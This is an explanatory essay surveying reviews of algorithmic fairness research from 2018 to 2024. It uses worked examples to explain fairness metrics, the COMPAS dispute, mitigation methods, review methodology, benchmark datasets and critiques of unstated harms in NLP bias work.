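# Reviews of AI fairness research, 2018 to 2024: what they cover and which gaps they report

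## What fairness research studies and how reviews of it are made

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and of ways to make them do so. A statistical model usually makes or informs these decisions, such as who gets a loan, whom an employer interviews, or which defendant waits for trial in jail. Research on the subject grew fast in the late 2010s, and many authors have reviewed it since about 2018. Most of these reviews end by describing what the research lacks, but reviewers disagree about what that is. Some want common ways of measuring fairness and better data. Others think researchers have neglected society, the people whom the decisions affect, or medicine. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly what fairness researchers measure and how reviewers draw conclusions about a field from its papers.

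A 2016 dispute over a risk score called COMPAS shows why fairness is hard to measure. The company Northpointe sold the score as an estimate of how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a score above "low". Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own table supports this, as 63% of the black and 59% of the white defendants with a score above "low" went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias and blamed faulty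 statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data that had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the error rates on which ProPublica based its case. The dispute was mainly about what counts as fair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the two sides were applying different criteria, and that a score that sometimes flags the wrong person cannot satisfy both when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

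### What the metrics compare

Each party had relied on a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. To compute one, an analyst needs to know each person's protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that is checked for unfair treatment (some authors write "sensitive attribute"). Deleting the attribute from the data does not prevent unfair treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that a model can often predict the attribute from other features. In a segregated city, for example, an address can reveal race. Deletion also makes it impossible to check for unfair treatment. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) notes that the law may forbid an organisation to collect the data it needs to look for discrimination.

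Most of the common metrics are group fairness metrics, which require some rate to be equal across groups. For example, a model might pick job candidates from two groups of 100 people each, where half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 20 |
| People the model selects | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people among them | 40 | 16 |
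| Unqualified people among them | 10 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.5 | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified who get in) | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who get in) | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Predictive value (share of those selected who are qualified) | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |

Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

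P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B).

This example fails demographic parity because the selection rates are 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could meet the metric by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out even a flawless model, which in this example would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. To select 50 from group B, the employer would have to take at least 30 unqualified people. This second objection is strong if the label "qualified" is sound, but much weaker if past discrimination affected who counts as qualified, because a flawless predictor of a biased label repeats the bias. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call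 for equal proportions.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who deserve a favourable decision. It requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B).

This holds in the example, at 0.8. Equalized odds is stricter, because it requires the same false positive rate as well:

P(selected | unqualified, group A) = P(selected | unqualified, group B).

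The example fails this test because the rates are 0.2 and 0.05, so an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to get through as an unqualified member of group B. How much this matters depends on what a "positive" decision does to a person. In hiring, a false positive is lucky for the applicant. With COMPAS, it was a person whom the score marked as a risk but who did not reoffend, and ProPublica's complaint was about these errors. Northpointe's defence corresponds to predictive parity, the last row of the table, which the example satisfies. The same decisions therefore pass two tests of fairness and fail two others.

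Individual fairness drops the comparison of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly, and they make it exact. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people with respect to the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which a model assigns person x to each possible outcome, and let D measure how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie. The model is fair if, for every pair of people,

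D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, and with the simplest choice of D, this means that two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of selection by at most ten percentage points. Somebody has to define d, which measures how alike two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues count finding a defensible measure among the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Group metrics don't need such a measure, only counts of decisions and outcomes, and this may be a good part of why researchers use them so much more.

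### Three points at which to intervene

A team that finds its model unfair by one of these metrics can try bias mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the outputs so that the model scores better. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on the subject and sorted them by the stage at which the method acts. They found 123 publications on methods that act before training, 212 on methods that act during it and 56 on methods that act after it, with some publications counted in more than one group.

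Pre-processing methods alter the data before training. Massaging swaps the labels of people near the line between acceptance and rejection, usually the same number in each direction. Reweighing weights each person by the share of the data that their combination of group and label would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the hiring example, a qualified member of group B would count 1.75 times and a qualified member of group A 0.7 times. With those weights, 35% of each group is qualified, so group membership no longer helps a model predict who is qualified.

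In-processing methods change what a model optimises during training. Training ordinarily minimises a loss function, a number that grows with the model's mistakes. Some methods add a term to this function that grows with discrimination, and others set a limit on how much the model may discriminate.

Hardt and colleagues' method works after training (post-processing). It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions using only each decision and the person's group. Suppose the employer in the example wants equalized odds and regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The decisions for group A would stand. In group B, each selected person would keep the place with probability 0.96, and each rejected person would gain one with probability 0.16. On average, the employer would then take 32 people from group B, 16 of them qualified. The true positive rate would stay at 0.8 and the false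 positive rate would rise to 0.2, so both would match group A. However, mistakes in group B would rise from 8 to 20, and only half of the people selected there would be qualified, so predictive parity would no longer hold. Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this loss of accuracy because it falls on the decision-maker, who can reduce it by building a more accurate model.

Where to intervene depends partly on access. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) recommends pre-processing to people who hold the training data and in-processing to people who control the model. Post-processing requires neither, so it is the natural choice for an organisation that has bought a finished system.

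### Why reviews multiplied, and what kinds there are

Methods and metrics of this sort multiplied quickly. Hort and colleagues found fewer than ten publications on bias mitigation in each year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. They counted only methods for tabular data, so these figures show only part of the field's growth. The conference now called FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) first met in 2018 and gave fairness researchers a venue of their own. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide*, trace the surge to ProPublica's report and to other public cases, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men. Once there were too many primary studies (papers that report original work) for anyone to keep up with, people wanted summaries of them. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem,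 AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, give this reason for their review, saying that with so much research on bias, somebody has to document its common themes.

Some of the summaries are much easier for readers to check than others. Narrative surveyors choose papers by judgement, without a stated search procedure. That suits a broad or young topic, and an expert may well choose better papers than a database search would return. But as *A guide to evaluating systematic reviews for the busy clinicians* points out, readers cannot tell whether such a survey covers all the relevant evidence or weighs it evenly. They also have to take on trust any claim in it that nobody has studied a question.

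A systematic review states its search method and its rules for including papers, and it extracts data from those papers using a fixed scheme. A scoping review begins with the same kind of search, then maps what researchers have studied without pooling their results. *Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) lists identifying knowledge gaps among the reasons to prefer a scoping review, which makes it the natural format for reporting what fairness research lacks. A tertiary review, called an umbrella review in medicine, is a review of reviews.

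A review's title does not reliably show which of these types it is. Dwivedi (2026), in *Step-by-step guide and checklists for selecting and conducting an evidence synthesis study*, complains that researchers who run any systematic search tend to call the result a systematic review, whatever its quality. Dwivedi says a good systematic review also has a narrow question and appraises the quality of every study it includes. Barr and colleagues call their review systematic, but they tally the metrics in a set of papers without grading the papers, so by that standard it is closer to a scoping review. Hort and colleagues call theirs a survey, though they describe their search in more detail than many systematic reviewers do.

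### The steps of a systematic review

Barr and colleagues reviewed which fairness metrics researchers currently use. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus and PubMed for papers from January 2023 to early March 2024 whose titles combined a term for machine learning, a word such as "predict" or "model", and one of "fairness", "bias" or "fair". This returned 110 records, or 76 after they removed duplicates. In screening, they kept journal articles and full conference papers in English that reported measurements of a model's fairness, which left 21 papers. They then coded each paper by the metrics it used and the type of each metric, and synthesized the results in a table of counts. Equal opportunity appeared in 11 papers, demographic parity in 10 and equalized odds in 8, while no paper used an individual fairness metric.

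Every step of a review involves a choice that can change its findings. The databases, venues, years and search words make up the search frame, which determines what papers a review can find. This review would have missed a paper on "discrimination" or "equity" in lending unless its title also contained one of the three chosen words. Larger reviews face the same problem and handle it in several ways. Hort and colleagues began with 100 publications from four earlier surveys. They searched six repositories in October 2021 and again in July 2022, checking titles, then abstracts, then whole papers. In the first round, Google Scholar returned 8,738 results, of which they checked the 1,000 ranked highest and kept 77. They then followed the reference lists of the papers they had kept, which is called snowballing, and found 78 more. Writing to the researchers whose work they had found added another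 32. The repository searches supplied only 131 of the 341 publications. Keywords alone would have missed most of what the team judged relevant, so reviewers who search only by keyword should be more cautious about reporting gaps.

Careful teams have more than one person screen papers, because screening depends on people as well as rules. For *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a scoping review of fairness in medicine, six reviewers searched five databases up to 21 December 2023 and split the results among three pairs. Both members of each pair screened the same papers separately, and the whole group discussed disagreements under a supervisor. They excluded any paper without a clear definition or quantification of fairness. This rule is a reasonable way to keep the papers comparable, but it also excludes studies of how patients experience an unfair system, for example, unless those studies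 define or measure fairness.

Reviews can code papers for much more than the metrics they use. Dolata and colleagues analysed 310 articles and recorded whether each took a technical or social approach, what part of a system it dealt with, whether it was general or tied to one field of application, and what research method it used. From a technical perspective, unfairness is a property of data or models that engineers can measure and correct, while from a social perspective it arises among people and institutions. Dolata and colleagues argue for a sociotechnical perspective, in which fairness is a joint product of a system and the people and institutions around it. Assigning these codes takes more judgement than recording the name of a metric, and two careful readers may well code the same paper differently.

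Many fairness reviewers have borrowed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), the common standard in medicine for reporting how a review was done. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) set out the current version in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, which contains a 27-item checklist and a template for a flow diagram. They ask reviewers to report the full search strategy for every database, the date of the last search, how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. The flow diagram shows how many records remained at each stage, from the first search to the final selection. Reviewers should also name papers that looked eligible but were excluded, give the reasons, and say whether they registered the review in advance. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* followed a separate PRISMA extension for scoping reviews.

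PRISMA, though, covers only how a review is reported. Page and colleagues say that nobody should use the checklist to judge how well a team carried out its review. A team can fully document a badly chosen search. They also wrote the checklist mainly for reviews of health interventions, where the studies estimate the effect of a treatment, so its items on effect sizes mostly don't apply when the result is a count of papers. A fairness review that uses PRISMA still lets readers see where its counts came from.

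### What a reported gap can mean

Reviewers who report a gap may mean only that there are few papers on a subject. Barr and colleagues, for example, found that none of their 21 papers used an individual metric. Such a count applies only to the papers covered by the search, and a wider search could overturn it. A low count also does not show by itself that more work is needed. Barr and colleagues suggest that individual metrics may be rare because ordinary good practice in training often satisfies them already, in which case the shortage would be fairly harmless. That explanation holds only if there is already an acceptable measure of how similar two people are, which Dwork and colleagues found very hard to supply.

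A reviewer who reports a gap may instead mean that the papers exist but lack some quality. Hort and colleagues were responding to a complaint in an earlier survey that it was unclear which data and metrics to use when evaluating a new mitigation method, and which existing methods to compare it with. Hundreds of publications propose such methods, but the problem is how the methods are tested, and another hundred papers with the same kind of testing would not fix it. To establish a gap like this, a reviewer has to define the quality in advance and then read each paper for it, because search results alone can't show whether it is missing.

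Sometimes a reviewer has to argue that an omission is a gap. Dolata and colleagues do this openly, describing their method as problematization, which means drawing out and questioning the assumptions behind a body of work, and contrasting it with filling gaps. They argue that researchers on both sides leave out how technical and social structures affect each other. Their coding of 310 articles shows what researchers assume, but a critic could accept every number and still deny that the assumptions are wrong or that anything is missing. Answering that critic requires an argument about what fairness is.

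The same sentence can have any of these meanings. "Research on fairness in medicine is lacking" might mean that a search found few clinical papers, that the clinical papers use metrics that don't help doctors, or that researchers have misunderstood what treating a patient fairly involves. More papers would address the first problem, and papers with more useful metrics would address the second, but neither would address the third.

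## The view that the gaps are technical

Many reviewers treat unfairness as something researchers can define, measure and correct, so the gaps they report are in the definitions, the measurements and the tests of corrective methods. Five surveys from 2018 to 2022 set out this view, though their evidence varies greatly.

The earliest of these reviews, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), grew out of a March 2018 meeting in Philadelphia, where about fifty experts from universities, industry and government met to assess the state of the young field. Chouldechova and Roth concentrated on theory and did not try to cover everything. They name three common causes of unfairness. The first is that data can carry old biases. A court, for example, wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. The second is that a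 model that minimises its average error will fit the majority best, because there are more of them. The third is that some data exist only if somebody takes a risk, since a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Chouldechova and Roth are dissatisfied with both main families of metrics. Group metrics guarantee nothing for any individual, while individual fairness requires such strong assumptions that they were unsure it could be used in practice.

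*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) is a broader narrative survey that defines 23 types of bias and ten notions of fairness. It arranges the biases around a loop in which data shape an algorithm, the algorithm shapes what users do, and users' behaviour becomes new data. The types range from historical bias, where accurate data reflect an unequal world, to funding bias, where researchers slant their results to please a sponsor. Mehrabi and colleagues name three remaining challenges: combining the many definitions of fairness into one, moving from equal treatment to giving people what they need to succeed, and finding instances of unfairness in a given dataset. They also chart earlier work by field and type of definition, and recommend the empty cells as places for new research, such as fairness to subgroups in community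 detection (finding clusters of users in a network). An empty cell is worth investigating, but it does not show that anyone needs the missing work.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020; final version 2024) is a survey for newcomers. It sorts mitigation methods by the stage at which they act and then into 11 finer areas. It closes with four dilemmas: fairness trades off against accuracy, notions of fairness conflict with one another, formal methods fit poorly with social context and policy, and the methods require skills that most people who now build models lack.

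Pessach and Shmueli's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) compares the strengths of the three kinds of mitigation, describes 12 datasets and identifies six young subfields. Their complaint about unclear evaluation prompted Hort and colleagues' survey.

Of the five teams, only Hort and colleagues describe a literature search, and it seems to have made a large difference. They started with 24 mitigation methods from Mehrabi and colleagues' survey, 30 from Pessach and Shmueli's, 70 from Caton and Haas's and 40 from another by Dunkelau and Leuschel. Because the lists overlapped, they yielded only 100 different publications, less than a third of the 341 in the final collection. Some of the other 241 are newer than the surveys, so the surveyors cannot have overlooked them all, but a reader who relied on any one of these surveys still saw a fairly small selection. The surveyors nevertheless report much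 the same gaps.

### Too many metrics and no rule for choosing

Hort and colleagues found 109 different fairness metrics in the 324 publications that reported experiments. The difference in selection rates was the most common, used in 136 publications, followed by equal opportunity, used in 91. Publications used two metrics on average, and 45% used only one. Caton and Haas point out that nobody has produced clear guidance on which metrics are best.

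Even the names and formulas of fairness measures vary between reviews. In one passage, Caton and Haas describe calibration as keeping false positive rates similar across groups. Hort and colleagues call a score calibrated if, for example, 75 of every 100 people who score 0.75 turn out to be positive cases. These two requirements can conflict.

The formula that Hort and colleagues give for equalized odds has a more serious problem, because it adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates and keeps the signs, so opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose a model selects 80% of the qualified people in group A and 70% in group B, along with 10% of the unqualified people in group A and 20% in group B. The gaps are +0.1 and −0.1, so the total is zero, which would normally mean perfect fairness, even though the model is worse at judging group B. Pessach and Shmueli avoid this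 by limiting each gap separately. A researcher who compares two published results for "equalized odds" needs to check which formula each team used.

### Why the metrics conflict

The choice of metric matters partly because even a good model generally can't satisfy every metric when groups have different base rates. Chouldechova proved this, as did Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A group's base rate is the share of its members who really have the outcome being predicted, such as being qualified or reoffending.

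The reason is simple arithmetic. For any one group, let p be the base rate, T the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and V the predictive value. The people whom the model selects correctly make up pT of the group, and those whom it selects wrongly make up (1 − p)F. Predictive value is the correct share of all selections:

V = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Rearranging this gives the false positive rate:

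F = T × (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p).

If two groups have the same T and V, only the last factor can differ between them, and it differs whenever their base rates do. In the earlier hiring example, T and V were both 0.8 in each group, so the first two factors multiply to 0.2. Half of group A was qualified, which makes the last factor 1 and F equal to 0.2. A fifth of group B was qualified, which makes the last factor 0.25 and F equal to 0.05. This gap cannot be closed while T and V stay at 0.8 in both groups. In general, groups with equal T and V but different base rates can have the same F only if the model never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

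The formula also helps explain the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica's published rates, before Barenstein's correction, imply that just over half of the black defendants and about 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with equal predictive value and equal true positive rates for both groups would still have flagged black defendants who did not reoffend at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants who did not reoffend. The actual ratio was about two, so the difference in base rates accounts for much of the disparity, but that does not make the disparity acceptable. The base rates come from arrests, and Chouldechova and Roth note that police probably arrest members of heavily policed minorities more often, especially for drug crimes.

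Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan worked with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. As Mehrabi and colleagues explain, the conflict here is between calibration and giving similar scores to people with the same outcome in different groups. If a score is calibrated in the sense that Hort and colleagues use, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Suppose also that qualified people have the same average score, a, in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average, b. With the base rates from the hiring example,

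0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. In other words, the score has to predict perfectly.

These proofs limit what research can do about the shortage of guidance. Mehrabi and colleagues want to synthesise the definitions into one, but no definition can include all the popular metrics if groups have different base rates. Pessach and Shmueli recommend choosing a metric to suit the legal, social and ethical setting. This is sensible, but the person choosing must still do most of the work of deciding which metric suits the setting. Caton and Haas want either a large comparison of the metrics and the values behind them, or methods that satisfy several metrics approximately.

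The approximate approach is more promising than the word "impossible" suggests. If the employer in the example raised predictive value from 0.8 to 0.95 in both groups and kept T at 0.8, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 15 percentage points to about 3. Better prediction can substantially reduce the conflict, at least where the labels are sound, but it does not help in choosing which metric to favour when prediction is poor.

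Caton and Haas recount that, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed many definitions of fairness, found that some were incompatible, and never agreed on which to use. Since the question has stayed open for half a century, more formulas alone probably won't settle it.

### Beyond single yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova and Roth observed in 2018 that most computer scientists working on fairness studied one-off classification, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data and then sorts people into categories. Two years later, Caton and Haas also found that research concentrated on classification, overwhelmingly with two categories. Hort and colleagues searched only for classification methods, so they cannot confirm how strong this concentration is.

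This limitation matters because many systems make a series of decisions that affect one another. Pessach and Shmueli give the example of policing. If a model sends more officers to an area, they will make more arrests, and the model will then predict still more crime there. Chouldechova and Roth add that a system made of fair parts may not be fair as a whole.

A hiring process can pass a fairness test at every stage and still fail it overall. Pessach and Shmueli describe a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a hiring process has three stages, and 50% of group A and 45% of group B pass each one, every stage meets the rule because group B's rate is 90% of group A's. Over the whole process, however, 12.5% of group A and about 9.1% of group B are hired, a ratio of only 73%, so auditing each stage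 separately would miss the problem.

Recommendation systems can be unfair at once to the users who receive recommendations and to the providers whom the system recommends. A job site might show well-paid jobs mainly to men and also show employers mainly men's profiles. Caton and Haas report that researchers have proposed separate criteria for each group. General solutions are hard to find because the interests involved vary between markets.

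Bias measurements can be uncertain outside classification, for example in language software. Many language systems have used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Researchers found that embeddings placed "computer programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman". Pessach and Shmueli explain a well-known remedy that uses pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction that represents gender, then removes that component from words that ought to be neutral. The bias of those words, measured along this direction, is then zero by definition. But later researchers trained a classifier on embeddings corrected this way and recovered most of the gender information, which showed that much of the bias remained.

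Mehrabi and colleagues describe similar work on other language tasks. In one study, researchers found that software relied on stereotypes about occupations when matching a pronoun such as "she" to a person in a sentence. They reduced the problem by adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped. This approach is practical for gender in English because a program can swap most of the relevant words, but it would be much harder to apply to class or disability.

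### The same few datasets

A researcher with a new mitigation method has to try it on some data, and most choose from a very short list. Hort and colleagues counted the datasets in the 324 publications with experiments. The three most popular were:

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1994 US census data | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | Customers of a German bank |
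| Outcome to predict | Income above $50,000 a year | New arrest within two years | Good or bad credit risk |
| Records | 48,842 | 6,167 or more, depending on the version | 1,000 |
| Publications using it | 249 (77%) | 166 (51%) | 97 (30%) |

The publications used 81 real datasets between them, but 48 of these appeared only once. The average publication used 2.7 datasets, and 90% used four or fewer. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, looked at fairness research more broadly, documented over two hundred datasets, and identified the same three as the most popular. Le Quy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, studied 15 datasets more closely, including how their features relate to protected attributes.

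Fabris and colleagues question whether any of these three popular datasets is suitable as a general benchmark for fairness. The labels in Adult, for example, depend on an arbitrary income threshold of $50,000. Hort and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who varied the threshold and found that both the fairness of models and the effects of mitigation changed with it. A method that looks good on Adult might therefore look worse if the threshold were $40,000.

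There is also disagreement about how much of the income gap in Adult is unfair. The women in the data worked fewer hours than the men on average, and Mehrabi and colleagues accept that a model may take this into account. On that view, a method that forces equal outcomes overcorrects. But women may work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care, in which case it is doubtful that hours justify the gap. The question can't be settled from the Adult data, and a researcher who reports only a difference in selection rates assumes without argument that the whole gap is unfair.

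The COMPAS data rely on arrests, which are a poor record of crime. Hort and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues, who object to using such data as a generic test without regard to how courts work. The name "COMPAS" is used for datasets of different sizes. ProPublica's two-year analysis covered 7,214 people, Pessach and Shmueli describe a version with 6,167, and Mehrabi and colleagues list 18,610 records. Two teams that report using COMPAS may therefore have tested their methods on different people.

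Results on German Credit are unreliable because the dataset is small. Suppose a researcher sets aside 300 of its 1,000 people for testing, 100 of those 300 belong to the smaller group, and a model's true approval rate is 70% for both groups. Chance alone would produce a gap of over five percentage points between the groups in more than a third of such samples, so some improvements in fairness on this dataset could easily be noise.

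Fabris and colleagues blame part of the trouble on what they call a documentation debt, meaning that information about many datasets is missing or scattered. This makes it easy to make mistakes. Pessach and Shmueli's summary of datasets lists a Mexican poverty survey as having 183 records, but their text says it covers 70,305 households and has 183 features.

Better datasets are available. Ding and colleagues built new ones from US census data for 2014 to 2018, and Fabris and colleagues describe hundreds of alternatives to the usual three. When Hort and colleagues ran their second search in July 2022, only three of the 324 publications had used the new census data. The data had been released only recently, so this is weak evidence that researchers are reluctant to switch, but it does show that supplying a better dataset isn't enough to get it widely used.

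### Trade-offs and weak tests

Pessach and Shmueli describe an inherent trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which many experiments support. A model that can use any pattern in the data will usually match the recorded outcomes at least as well as one that must also equalise some rate across groups. How much accuracy to give up is an open question, which they list among the field's main challenges.

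How much accuracy a fairness method sacrifices depends on whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted. Caton and Haas point out that discrimination may have raised accuracy in the first place. If managers promoted men too readily, a model that also favours men will match the promotion records well, and correcting it will look like a loss of accuracy. Chouldechova and Roth note that anyone can see the fall in measured accuracy at once, whereas seeing the benefit depends on believing that the recorded world should not be copied. A reported two-point drop in accuracy therefore means little without an explanation of how the labels were produced.

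The weaknesses in testing are harder to excuse. Pessach and Shmueli discuss several studies that compared mitigation methods, none of which found one method to be best overall. In one study, the results changed with the metric, the dataset and even the random split between training and test data. A convincing test of a new method should therefore vary all three.

Hort and colleagues found that most publications tested their mitigation methods narrowly. In 45% of publications the method was evaluated with a single metric, and in 70% it was tried on only one type of model. Only 143 of the 324 publications reported how many different splits of the data were tried. Many included no comparison with another mitigation method, including 44% of publications on pre-processing methods, 36% of those on in-processing and 31% of those on post-processing. The most common comparison was with the original,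 uncorrected model, which is about the weakest baseline a mitigation method should beat.

These findings are the best evidence for the technical view, because Hort and colleagues counted specific practices in the papers they read. They also make the hundreds of existing methods look less impressive. If most were tested properly, some would probably work only on the Adult dataset, with a particular metric and a lucky split of the data.

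### What later reviews add

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that try to achieve both kinds of fairness. Chouldechova and Roth listed this among the field's open problems in 2018, when they could point to only a few early attempts. Researchers have since made progress, developing enough methods to fill a review and sort into types.

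Group fairness and individual fairness still conflict. Suppose an employer equalises selection rates by setting a pass mark of 70 for group A and 60 for group B. Two applicants who score 65, one from each group, will then receive different decisions, which violates individual fairness. With one pass mark for everybody, similar applicants receive similar decisions, but the groups may have very different selection rates. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite proofs that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible under common conditions, except in trivial cases, and report that most researchers still study them separately. Individual fairness is also still rarely used in practice because there is no good measure of how similar two people are.

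Other recent reviewers reached similar conclusions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues summarise a systematic review by Rabonato and Berton (2025), who searched the ACM, IEEE and Springer databases and likewise pointed to conflicts between definitions of fairness and between fairness and accuracy. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also cite Bernard and Balog (2025), who found that researchers studying search engines and other information retrieval systems had hardly explored individual fairness.

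Some of the old habits persist in a 2026 paper by Benítez-Peña and colleagues. For simplicity, they present their definitions for a yes-or-no decision and two groups, but they say that most of the definitions extend further. They also give the wrong formula for predictive parity, a common metric. Their formula compares selection rates among people with a positive outcome, which measures equal opportunity instead. The error suggests that the confusion over names and notation has not gone away.

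Progress is clearer on sharing code, which other researchers need to repeat a test. Hort and colleagues found code for 46% of the publications from 2018, 49% of those from 2019 and 71% of those from 2020. Free software packages also make comparisons easier. AI Fairness 360, for example, included 13 mitigation methods by March 2023, which is a small part of the literature but enough to test a new method against.

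### The case for technical gaps

The strongest argument for this view is that its advocates name gaps specific enough for others to check and, in many cases, close. Hort and colleagues recommend testing each new method on at least three datasets. Anyone can check whether a paper does so, or repeat their count on later papers to see whether the average number of datasets has risen above 2.7 or the share of papers using a single metric has fallen below 45%. Pessach and Shmueli ask for a common benchmarking framework, and it will be fairly obvious if one appears and people use it. The complaint that researchers don't care enough about justice may be true and more important, but it is harder to tell when they have addressed it.

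Precision has also settled at least one real argument. ProPublica and Northpointe accused each other of bad statistics, but the proofs showed that both could have their figures right. This result is valuable whatever one's politics, and it would have been hard to reach without treating fairness as a mathematical property.

A measurable gap isn't necessarily the most important one, and closing one technical gap can widen another. Hort and colleagues advise researchers to include at least the Adult and COMPAS datasets so that others can compare results easily. This would improve benchmarking but keep the field dependent on two datasets whose faults they have themselves described. Researchers could avoid this by using the old datasets only for comparison and drawing their conclusions from better ones, although every paper would then take more work.

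The choice of metric is a harder case. Mathematics can show an employer or a court which combinations of metrics are possible and what trade-offs each involves, but not whether it is worse to reject a qualified applicant or to jail someone who would not have reoffended. Caton and Haas come close to conceding this. They acknowledge critics who expect technical efforts to fail without a better understanding of social context and policy, and they agree that researchers often overlook philosophical debates about what fairness is. They reply that the underlying problem is a shortage of realistic data. This is partly right, since researchers can learn little about hiring from a model built on a 1994 census. But Caton and Haas also admit that companies can't simply hand over their data and that researchers can't solve the problem alone. Getting better data would require agreements with companies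 and policymakers, and policymakers have had little part in fairness research.

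## The view that fairness research neglects society and power

A second group of reviewers thinks that better data and metrics would not fix the main problem. In their view, unfairness starts in institutions such as police forces, courts and employers, so researchers who look only at a model's data and outputs will miss most of it. These reviewers also count, but mostly what papers leave out, such as a stated harm or a named group of people, so the strength of each finding depends a good deal on what the reviewers were looking for.

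### Harms that papers leave unstated

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Blodgett and colleagues searched the field's main archive for the keywords "bias" and "fairness", discarded papers that used the words in other senses, and followed citations to and from the papers they found. They probably missed little, because a check of leading conferences in neighbouring fields found no additional papers.

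They sorted each paper twice, first by the harm its authors gave as their motivation and then by the harm the proposed method measured or reduced. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others, or ignores it. A paper could fall into several categories, and 20 surveys and frameworks had their own category.

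| Harm | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The most damaging finding, in the first row, is that thirty papers appealed to harms such as lost jobs but only four offered a way to measure or reduce them. Typically, researchers showed that word embeddings contain stereotypes and suggested that the embeddings might end up in software that screens résumés, but never tested any such software. Blodgett and colleagues think these researchers should have treated the stereotypes as harmful in themselves, without relying on untested effects on hiring to show that the work mattered.

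Blodgett and colleagues also found that 16% of the papers had a vague motivation or none, and that 32% showed no apparent normative concern, meaning no view about which behaviour is good or harmful. Authors in the second group often objected to bias only because it made a system less accurate. Together these are less than half of the papers, so most authors did express some concern about harm. Blodgett and colleagues criticize many of these authors for not explaining who would be harmed and how, but do not say how many.

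Their examples do show how much confusion the omission can cause. Different researchers used "racial bias" to describe embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words, software that reads different emotions into a sentence when the name in it changes, and filters that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, while the third concerns the people who wrote it. A method that fixed one of these problems might not help with the others.

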